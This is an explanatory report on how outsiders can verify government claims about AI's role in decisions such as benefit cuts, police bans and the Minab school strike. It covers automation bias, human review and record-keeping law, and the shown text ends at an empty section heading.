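# Verifying government claims about how AI was used in consequential decisions

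## What governments say about their use of AI, and what checking it takes

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whose benefits to stop, which grants to cancel, whom to detain or deport, and which targets to strike. The software is usually a decision-support system, which ranks, flags or recommends while an official formally decides. Agencies describe this software in statements to parliaments and courts, in public registers, and in letters to the people concerned. They commonly say that AI was only advisory, that a person made the decision, or that nobody used AI.

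Verifying an agency's statement about its use of AI means testing it against evidence that the agency could not easily have forged or selected. A second assurance from the same agency is not enough, even if the official who gives it is honest. Verification matters most for consequential decisions, meaning state decisions that seriously affect people. Someone who loses an income or the right to stay in the country needs to know what there is to contest.

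### Five kinds of claim

Agencies make claims of five kinds about AI in a decision:

1. Whether anyone used AI. New Zealand officials wrote that their agency "does not utilise ChatGPT" in the Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding artificial intelligence advice transcripts to the Minister* (2026).
2. Which system they used. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disclosed that the company NEC supplies the technology behind Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app for immigration officers, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.
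3. What part the system played. DHS maintains that the outputs of ELITE, a tool that gives deportation officers leads with addresses, "do not serve as a principal basis for decisions".
4. How a person reviewed the output. In WISeR, a trial in which AI evaluates requests for treatment under Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR payment methodology*.
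5. How accurate or fair the results were. DHS claims that Mobile Fortify can "determine or verify" a person's identity, a phrase that Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, quoted.

Different claims need different evidence. A purchase contract may be enough to show which system an agency bought, but a claim about accuracy needs test results on cases where the right answer is known. A claim about review needs some record of what the reviewer did.

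### Why non-use is the hardest to prove

A single saved prompt can prove that an official used AI, but to prove that nobody did, an agency has to rule out AI use on every work computer and personal phone, by every contractor, and through the AI features that suppliers now build into search engines and office software.

A case involving an English police force shows how easily government accounts of AI use can go wrong. In October 2025 a safety group convened by Birmingham's city council barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, largely on the advice of West Midlands Police. One police document for the group cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. When MPs asked about it on 1 December, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the error came from an AI search.

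When MPs asked again on 6 January 2026, Guildford told them, "We do not use AI," according to the transcript in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said an officer had googled the fixture. The chair asked whether that meant Google's AI function, and Guildford replied that it was just a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee that the match "arose as result of a use of Microsoft Copilot", an AI assistant, as quoted in Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* (2026).

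Guildford said the truth had emerged while the force was answering a separate inquiry by the police inspectorate, so the MPs' questions alone did not uncover it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody told Guildford about it at first. Besides the invented fixture, some of the claims about violence by Maccabi fans in Amsterdam, which police sent to the safety group six days before the ban, also came from an AI search.

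AI use by individual staff is a continuing problem for any agency that wants to deny outright that it used AI. In October 2026, England's police watchdog was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

Public lists of AI systems are of limited help in checking government claims. DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) covers "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, so the department may use tools that aren't on it. Lists may also include tools that an agency says it doesn't use. The US Federal Aviation Administration denied having ChatGPT in any of its systems after its parent department had listed the agency as using the chatbot to write code, according to FedScoop's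 *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*.

### From a record to a conclusion

Any check on a claim about AI depends on five conditions. A record of the relevant events must exist. It must be authentic, meaning that it is what it is presented as and that nobody has altered it since it was made (the lack of alteration is called integrity). It must be complete, with no relevant event missing. Someone independent of the agency must be able to see it. Finally, it must bear on the claim, so that its contents would be different if the claim were false.

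Suppose a city's software compares Anna's bank data with the income she declared, gives her a fraud score of 87 out of 100 and recommends ending her housing benefit. A caseworker ends it the same morning. Anna appeals, and the city replies that the software only advised and that the caseworker reached his own view.

Suppose first that the software displayed the score but never saved it, and the file holds only the letter to Anna. Neither she nor the city can show what the caseworker saw or whether he looked at anything besides the score.

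Or the file does contain a note, "payslips checked, undeclared earnings confirmed", but it is not authentic. The caseworker typed it three weeks later, after the appeal had arrived, and the system let him backdate it.

An incomplete record can mislead even if every entry is true. Suppose every entry in the city's benefits system is genuine, but the caseworker also pasted Anna's details into a chatbot on his own phone and copied its reasons into the letter. The city could hand over everything it has, and the most important exchange would still be missing.

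Independent access can fail even when the records are perfect. The city's lawyers read them all, then tell the tribunal that the software supplier's trade secrets prevent disclosure. They offer instead a one-page summary written by the department that stopped the benefit, so Anna again has to take the city's word for it.

Finally, the tribunal may get every record and still be unable to check the claim. The city claimed that the caseworker reached his own view. The log shows that he opened the file at 10:14 and pressed "confirm" at 10:15. One minute looks short for a careful review, but the time stamps can't establish what he thought about.

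Outsiders run into the same breaks in real cases. The decisive evidence for the Birmingham ban was a conversation with Dutch police commanders, who later disputed the English account of it. The force had not kept its officer's handwritten notes, and the Home Affairs Committee found it "difficult to assess what exactly was said". In the United States, an expert told FedScoop that the border agency had done the work behind one entry in the DHS inventory and "then deleted the evidence of it". The Environmental Protection Agency refused to release its impact assessments for high-impact AI tools, so outsiders cannot judge their quality. Campaigners have appealed, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026).

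### Why a claim may be false

A false claim can come from ignorance within the agency, careless wording or deliberate deceit. The cause matters because each one damages different links in the chain.

When officials make false claims out of ignorance, the cause is mostly missing or incomplete records. An officer who uses an unapproved tool leaves no record in the systems the agency searches, and a colleague who doesn't know about the tool won't think to look elsewhere. The agency's spokesman then gives a false answer in good faith. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, though it found that others in the force had disclosed the use of AI by the time of the January hearing. It criticised "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Better logs would have helped in this case only if someone had read them.

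Careless wording can leave a claim without a fixed meaning, and then no record can confirm or refute it. Shortly after telling MPs "We do not use AI", Guildford began a sentence with "We have not routinely used AI", a much weaker claim that was compatible with what had happened. The phrase "determine or verify" is similarly loose. Verifying an identity means comparing a face with one stored face, while determining it means searching for a match among a great many, so a low error rate on the first task is little evidence of a low error rate on the second.

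Under a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, federal AI counts as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. High-impact tools carry duties, including an impact assessment and a chance for people to appeal. FedScoop reported that, of the tools in active use at DHS, the department classified 51 as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact, and presumed another 46 to be high-impact but then decided that they were not. ELITE is one of the 46.

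How much influence makes something "a principal basis"? Just Security, writing about an earlier rule with the same phrase, noted that neither the budget office nor DHS had explained it further, and argued that an important factor should be enough. Froude makes the same case with surveillance towers on the Mexican border, which pick out likely people and alert agents. DHS's position is that such a tower "merely alerts". Froude answers that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Froude is surely right about the influence. But a complete log of every alert and patrol would not end the argument, since the two sides disagree about the words. (Froude regards the phrase as a loophole that DHS exploits, in which case "careless" is too kind.)

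An official who wants to deceive can break any of the links by not making a record, backdating one, handing over a flattering selection, pleading secrecy or answering a narrower question than the one asked. Forgery is the danger specific to deceit, since people who are merely ignorant or vague have no reason to alter a record, and techniques that protect the integrity of records are useful mainly against liars. Deceit is also hard to prove from a gap in the files. The Home Secretary told the House of Commons, in a debate that Westminster Brief reproduced, that the inspectorate had judged record keeping at West Midlands Police to be "poor", and in a force like that a missing notebook could be due to dishonesty or just bad habits.

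### Who the outsiders are

People affected by a decision normally see a letter and, if they ask, some of their file. Often nobody tells them that software was involved. But they know the facts of their own lives and may be the first to notice an error.

Courts can see far more. In a US lawsuit, a judge can examine the administrative record (the documents the agency considered) and may allow discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This evidence can support a finding like the one in the humanities grants case, where the court treated ChatGPT's classifications as "the Government's own", according to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*. But a court looks only when someone sues, and then mainly at the dispute in front of it.

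Legislatures can summon officials and request documents about a whole programme. The Home Affairs Committee obtained recordings of the safety group's meetings and police intelligence reports. But its members learned from a newspaper, on the day of the January hearing, that police had received intelligence in September about local people planning to arm themselves against the visiting fans. Guildford explained, "This is the first time specifically that you have asked for that detail."

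Journalists and campaign groups work from published registers, leaks and freedom-of-information requests, and they often have to go to court to get the records they request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued in March 2026 for records on the Medicare trial and published more than 800 further pages in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). Earlier releases from the same suit had revealed delays and denials of care, and reports of harm to patients.

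Other states have no general right to any of these records, so they rely on their own evidence about events. Dutch police could contradict the English account of Amsterdam because they had been there, but they had no way of knowing that Copilot had supplied part of that account. Foreign governments are in a similar position after a military strike. They can examine the damage, as at the school in Minab, Iran, but not what the attacker's officers saw on their screens. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

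### Classification and legitimate secrecy

Classification is a government's system for restricting information whose release could damage national security. The United States has three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, based on how much damage officials expect from a leak. To read a classified record, an official generally must have a clearance, granted after a background check, and need to know the contents for a particular job. Agencies also withhold a lot of unclassified material, such as personal data, police intelligence and suppliers' trade secrets.

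Governments can have legitimate reasons to keep records of AI use secret. A useful decision record contains the inputs, the AI's outputs, the human actions and the reasons for them. If the input was an intercepted phone call, disclosing the record would reveal to the caller that someone was listening. If it was a tip, the record may identify the informant. Intelligence agencies call these their sources and methods. The outputs can also reveal weaknesses. A test report showing that a border camera system misses people at dusk would help people cross undetected, and fraudsters who learn the score that triggers an inspection will try to stay just below it.

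Police witnesses at the January hearing were wary for this reason. When an MP pressed Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara to list the intelligence behind the ban, he spoke of being "cautious" and named only general types, such as informants and "technical feed". The MP suspected that police had little intelligence to withhold. She may have been wrong, since police did hold the September intelligence, but she could not have known that from his answer.

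Secrecy leaves records intact but limits who can examine them, and it can hide an embarrassing mistake as easily as it protects an informant. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbade officials to classify a record to hide an error, but only someone who can read the record can tell whether they obeyed. The Home Affairs Committee dealt with this problem by accepting some evidence in confidence, including evidence that claims about Amsterdam had come from Copilot. It used that evidence in its conclusions but did not publish it, so on this point the public has to rely on the committee's word instead of the force's.

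## Did a human decide? Evidence about the human role

Officials most often defend their use of AI by saying that a person made the final decision. This is usually true in the formal sense that somebody with the authority to say no signed the letter or pressed "confirm", and a login record may be enough to prove it. It is harder to show that this person exercised real judgment, meaning that they understood the case, had a realistic chance of noticing a wrong recommendation, and could have stopped it.

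"A person decided" can also describe very different amounts of involvement. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), specialists distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves each decision, a human on the loop, who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. An official over the loop may never open an individual file. The same work gives two conditions for human control: the system must respond to the human's reasons (tracking), and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it (tracing). A signature from an official who had no idea how the software reached its answer doesn't meet the tracing condition.

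### Signs of real judgment

Time per case is the easiest sign to check from outside. In an invented example, a targeting system produces 1,000 recommendations in a day and the command says that people review every one. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock (which takes at least 60 people on eight-hour shifts) have 20 × 24 = 480 hours between them, so each recommendation gets at most 0.48 hours on average, or about 29 minutes. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers take breaks, hand over shifts and talk to lawyers. If two people must look at each target, each has at most about 14 minutes on average. If one person reviews each target but 100 difficult cases take two hours each, the other 900 get less than 19 minutes on average.

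This calculation needs only the workload and the staffing, which an agency can sometimes release without identifying any cases. It can refute a claim that every case got an hour's scrutiny, but it can't confirm that anyone scrutinised anything, since a file may sit open for 29 minutes with nobody reading it. A short review isn't always careless either. A plainly correct recommendation may need only a minute, and people may have done the hard thinking earlier. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues for moving human judgment to a point where people have full information and no time pressure, instead of requiring it in the seconds of a live engagement. That is sensible as long as the information is still correct when the missile is launched.

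What the reviewer could see matters at least as much as how long they looked. In the earlier illustration, Anna's caseworker might have had on his screen the score of 87 and an explanation of it. Because the same software produced both, he would have needed her payslips to find a mistake, however carefully he read. Explanations are an unreliable substitute for such records. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they can increase over-reliance on AI, and they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone. An outsider should therefore ask to see what was on the reviewer's screen, including the dates of the data.

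The reviewer also needs the power to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. In the Medicare trial, the rule that a clinician must review every refusal doesn't reveal what happens to one who keeps disagreeing with the software. Useful evidence includes:

- whether overriding the system takes a written justification when approving takes one click
- whether managers set targets for cases per hour
- how often supervisors reverse a reviewer's refusal
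- whether a refusal actually stops the decision, or only sends it to someone else for approval

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Agencies and their critics both cite the share of AI recommendations that reviewers approve, but that figure can't settle whether reviewers are rubber-stamping. Critics treat a 98% approval rate as proof that they are, while an agency can say the rate is high because the system is good.

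| For every 1,000 recommendations | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers reject | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers approve | 0 | 180 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |

Reviewers in Office A catch every error. Those in Office B catch one in ten, and 180 people suffer the consequences, yet the two offices report the same approval rate. (The table assumes that neither office rejects any correct recommendations.)

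In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of correct ones that they reject, the rejection rate is

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An outsider who knows only *r* has one equation with three unknowns. Even a low approval rate doesn't show that reviewers exercised judgment. A reviewer who rejects every tenth case unread disagrees with the system 10% of the time without exercising judgment, so *c* and *f* are equal. Reviewers who exercise judgment reject wrong recommendations much more often than correct ones, which creates a gap between *c* and *f*.

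Planted errors measure *c* directly. A tester slips recommendations known to be wrong into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers reject. With 50 planted errors, Office A would reject all 50 and Office B about five. Office B's 10% catch rate, combined with its 2% rejection rate, also implies that about 20% of the software's recommendations there are wrong. Planting recommendations known to be correct would measure *f* in the same way.

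A test that plants errors in reviewers' queues is only useful if it is realistic. Reviewers mustn't be able to recognise the planted cases, and there have to be enough of them that chance doesn't determine the result. An agency that picks its own errors can choose obvious ones, such as a benefit claimant aged 140. The errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, and reviewers should be able to detect them from the information on their screens. If they can't, a low score reflects bad data rather than lazy staff, though the person affected by the decision is no better off. In a live targeting queue, the tester also needs a reliable way to stop an approved fake before anyone acts on it.

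A gentler design gives some of the same information. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. If the agency saves both the initial and final answers, an auditor can also count how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation, and whether the change made them right or wrong. That record is much better evidence that "AI only advised" than a signature on a form.

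### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants followed an automated recommendation they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and military settings showed that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental strain.

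The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises a more recent experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI help. Some of the suggestions labelled as coming from an AI were wrong, and people were less likely to correct them when a correction took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. Because this was a randomised trial, the result on effort is good reason to check how many clicks an override takes. But correcting annotations is very different from ending somebody's benefit, and the report notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

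Language models may make the problem worse, because they supply fluent reasons with every answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that such explanations make the advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which people who had fluent help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging answers from an AI that they know to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It concludes that it is hard to give these people meaningful help. An official who reviews a capable model's recommendations is in much the same position as the people in these studies.

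A serious objection to this evidence is that trained officials may do better than the laboratory results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it used experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the studies that found it recruited participants on Amazon's crowdwork site, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did realistic tasks. (The survey's breakdown of its nine positive studies adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate.)

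Professional reviewers may behave differently from crowdworkers in some offices, but a reviewer with a long queue, a quota and no contact with the people affected has a lot in common with a crowdworker. Professionals can also err by relying too little on a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier practice. The claim that the tool only advised those judges therefore became more accurate over time. The same work describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions any more accurate. Participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened.

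None of these experiments tested targeting officers using a military system, and few tested serving officials of any kind. So the research gives good reason to doubt an unsupported claim of human review, but it can't show how often reviewers at a particular agency catch errors. Only a test inside that agency can measure that, and the agency would have to repeat it because reviewers' behaviour can change over time, as the Kentucky judges' did.

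### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, reports at least 157 deaths, including 123 children, none older than 13. The local prosecutor counted 156, and Iranian state media had earlier reported 168.

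President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that US military investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. About four months after the strike, Trump was still saying, "I don't think it was us," according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

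The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, the Iranians fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. Public satellite images showed the change. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the armed forces, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, reportedly used that entry to produce the strike coordinates without checking it against current imagery.

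Parts of the US government had better information. One analyst identified the building as a school as long as seven years ago, an official told the Associated Press, but the people who developed targets never learned of it. CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool also detected the changes but its findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

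#### What commanders said about AI

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, confirmed in a video message that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran. He said the tools sift huge amounts of data in seconds and stressed that humans always make the final call on targets (The Truth International, *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*). He was describing the campaign in general. On the school, a US official told the Washington Post that the mistake was probably due to an intelligence error about the target location, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried.

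Defense Department policy also requires humans to select all targets (Defense One, 2026). Usually, a specialist matches each target with available munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, and planning staff turn the list into a war plan and then into orders for air units. Several people can therefore object. But Defense One argues that the strike shows AI moving targets through these steps faster than humans can validate them.

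The main software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Stanley said it also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Futurism reported that the military also relied on an Anthropic chatbot during the offensive, but nobody has publicly tied the chatbot to the choice of the school.

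#### What the press reported from the inquiry

Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, gives the fullest account of AI's part. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the sources said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff placed too much confidence in those recommendations. Work on proposed target lists, which had taken hours in earlier conflicts, took minutes with Maven. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their role.

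Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a strongly partisan account, Bloomberg added on 15 October that the finished inquiry would blame flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI.

Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* held people responsible. Semafor noted that software can compare satellite images for changes, but experts did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Without one, Semafor reported, staff working from old data would have had little reason to question the site's military status. According to Futurism, officials told the New York Times that bombing the school was "human error" regardless of how the target was selected. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI,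 for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places the Minab school strike in a series with the American strikes on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and on misidentified civilians there in 2021, which killed ten.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If staff trusted a recommendation too much, that is both a human error and an error involving AI. The accounts mainly disagree about what would have happened without Maven. If a slower process would have used the same outdated entry and the same people, AI made little difference to what happened to the school. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues instead that AI, though it did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, carried it into decisions at great speed and scale and left fewer opportunities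 to verify it. On this view, the lost hours matter because someone might have used them to look at a recent photograph.

The speed argument seems plausible, but the published evidence isn't enough to establish it. An investigator would need to know how long officers spent on this target, whether Maven displayed the age of the DIA entry, whether anyone had requested newer images, and how often the same staff rejected other recommendations that week. Estimating how often staff catch errors takes many cases, not just one in which they missed a school.

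Maven's accuracy figures are of little help here. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The figures are old, and they measure object recognition, which was not the problem at Minab. The missiles hit the building that the planners had chosen, and the mistake was about who was inside.

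#### The UN findings and the missing report

On 17 September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 dead and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quoted the offence as "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quoted it as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission concluded that the United States had targeted the building wilfully, meaning recklessly, and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence".

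The quoted passages don't mention AI. The mission's reasoning doesn't depend on it, since a military must verify a target whether software or a colleague suggested it. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), so it had to work without American help. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible, Crust News reported.

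The American inquiry could show what role AI played, but CENTCOM commissioned it and has been reviewing its findings, so the command whose officers chose the target also controls the evidence. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. One official told CNN that CENTCOM had "blocked anyone from looking into it", as quoted by Crust News.

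The White House said on 10 March that the Defense Department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Cooper acknowledged in May that the school attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Around then, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said they would come out "when the appropriate time is right". The Associated Press noted that after the 2021 strike in Kabul, the department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

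On 13 October Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth asking for the status of the investigation and a public release date, with a reply due by 26 October. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus told a conference in India that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the decision. EconoTimes pointed out that this was his own assessment.

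The Pentagon had announced no release date by then, and no news of the report's publication had surfaced by early December. Everything known about its findings on AI still comes from anonymous sources.

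## Logs and records of AI-assisted decisions

Investigators can answer the open questions about the Minab strike only if a system recorded the answers at the time. The answers might be in a decision record or in an audit log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system and its users did. Parts of the decision record can come from the audit log, but the official has to supply the reasons for the decision.

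### What a decision record needs

The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (August 2025) gives a fairly full list of the AI records to keep. It tells system owners to keep all user interactions as official records, including prompts and AI-generated content. They must also capture "iteration". This matters because an official can ask a chatbot the same question five times and save only the answer that suits them.

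*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It calls instead for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

The table combines these lists with what an outsider would need, and fills them in for Anna, the invented housing-benefit claimant.

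| Field | Entry in Anna's record | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and official | Housing benefit ended on 3 March by caseworker 214 | Question the right person and check their authority |
| System, version and settings | Fraud checker 4.2, which recommends ending benefit at scores of 80 or more | Look for known faults in that version |
| Input or prompt | Bank deposits from August to January; declared income of £1,100 a month | Spot wrong, missing or outdated data |
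| Output | Score 87; "end benefit"; "undeclared deposit of £2,400 on 12 January" | Run version 4.2 again on the same input |
| Other AI use | None declared | Compare with the logs of the city's chatbot |
| What the reviewer saw | The score, the recommendation, the explanation and a link to Anna's payslips | Judge whether the reviewer could have noticed an error |
| What the reviewer did | Pressed "confirm" without opening the payslips | Compare with the claim of independent review |
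| Times | Score produced at 02:10; file opened at 10:14; decision confirmed at 10:15 | Check the order of events and the time spent |
| Reasons | "Undeclared earnings", typed at 10:15 | Compare with the evidence |
| Later changes | None | Detect backdating |

Suppose the £2,400 deposit was a loan from Anna's sister. Anna can see from the record that this is the deposit she needs to explain, which the letter ending her benefit may never have mentioned. The record is also strong evidence against the city's claim that the caseworker reached his own view, because it shows that he opened only the software's output and then repeated its conclusion. He may still have had a private reason, but the city would have to produce it.

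Recording the version number makes a rerun possible. If the record shows that version 4.2 gave an input a score of 87, running that version on the same input should give 87 again. If it gives 60, some part of the record is wrong. Reruns work less well with chatbots, because a chatbot may word its answer differently each time and suppliers withdraw old models. The saved output is usually the only good evidence of what an official read from a chatbot.

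### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). This category includes many tools for public benefits, policing and migration. The logs must help people monitor the system and notice when it becomes risky or changes substantially. These purposes concern how the system runs more than whether any single decision was sound. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. A benefits tool could plausibly comply with a log that includes scores and error messages but nothing the caseworker saw.

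The Act is much more precise about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. For these systems, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An outsider could use these fields to find the officer who approved a false match. They would be little help in counting the matches the system missed, because the Act requires logging input only when it led to a match.

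The supplier and the agency must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change that period. When police run face recognition on recorded footage, they must document each use in the police file and show that documentation to regulators on request, except for "sensitive operational data".

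Agencies must tell people when a high-risk system helped decide their case, but the logging articles don't entitle those people to see the logs. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the regulator, which may be the more realistic route for someone like Anna.

These rules do not cover the most secretive uses, because the Act excludes systems that governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The word "exclusively" means that a tool also used for ordinary policing should still fall under the Act. But Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. An interior ministry that wants to avoid logging therefore has some room to argue that its system is exempt.

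The duties on logs also don't apply yet. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026 for most government uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) called this the law's most consequential change.

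Systems already in service by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs a fraud checker in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the logging rules apply. The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national regulators were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

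### US federal records law

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their decisions adequately, whatever tools they use. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), dated 21 August, explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer counts as one depends on what the agency did with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system.

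The agency applies this test itself, which is a serious weakness for anyone checking its claims. If the agency believes AI played no part in a decision, it will also conclude that it did not rely on the chats. It can then delete them without an approved schedule, unless a lawsuit or another law requires it to keep them. Outsiders would then lose evidence that could have shown the agency was wrong.

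Suppose an official asks ChatGPT which of 200 grants to cancel, reads the answer, closes the window and types up a list. She relied on the answer, so it ought to count as a record. But the National Archives advises that an agency has not necessarily received material that a company such as OpenAI "passively" retains, unless someone captures it in an agency system. If her managers regard the chat as preliminary research, nobody has to save it. FedScoop noted a similar exception for AI material that staff keep only for "personal convenience".

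Even AI material that counts as a record may soon be destroyed. Agencies can destroy "transitory" records, those needed for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, as soon as they have no further use for them. They can destroy "intermediary" records once the next record exists. An AI draft of a letter ending someone's grant could be an intermediary record, which the agency could destroy when the final letter goes out.

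The guidance applies an old rule about paper notes to AI chats. Under that rule, officials need not keep rough notes that they never circulated or relied on. This makes sense for notes because they contain only the author's own thoughts, but a chat with an AI system brings in outside advice, and people may later dispute whether that advice shaped the decision.

Agencies may keep more than the guidance requires. Their policies must allow "proper scrutiny" by Congress and protect the rights of people affected, and a cautious agency could read that as a reason to save every prompt in a benefits case. *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025) reported the Army's memo a year before the Archives acted. The memo shows that a very large organisation was prepared to order this kind of record-keeping.

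### National-security systems

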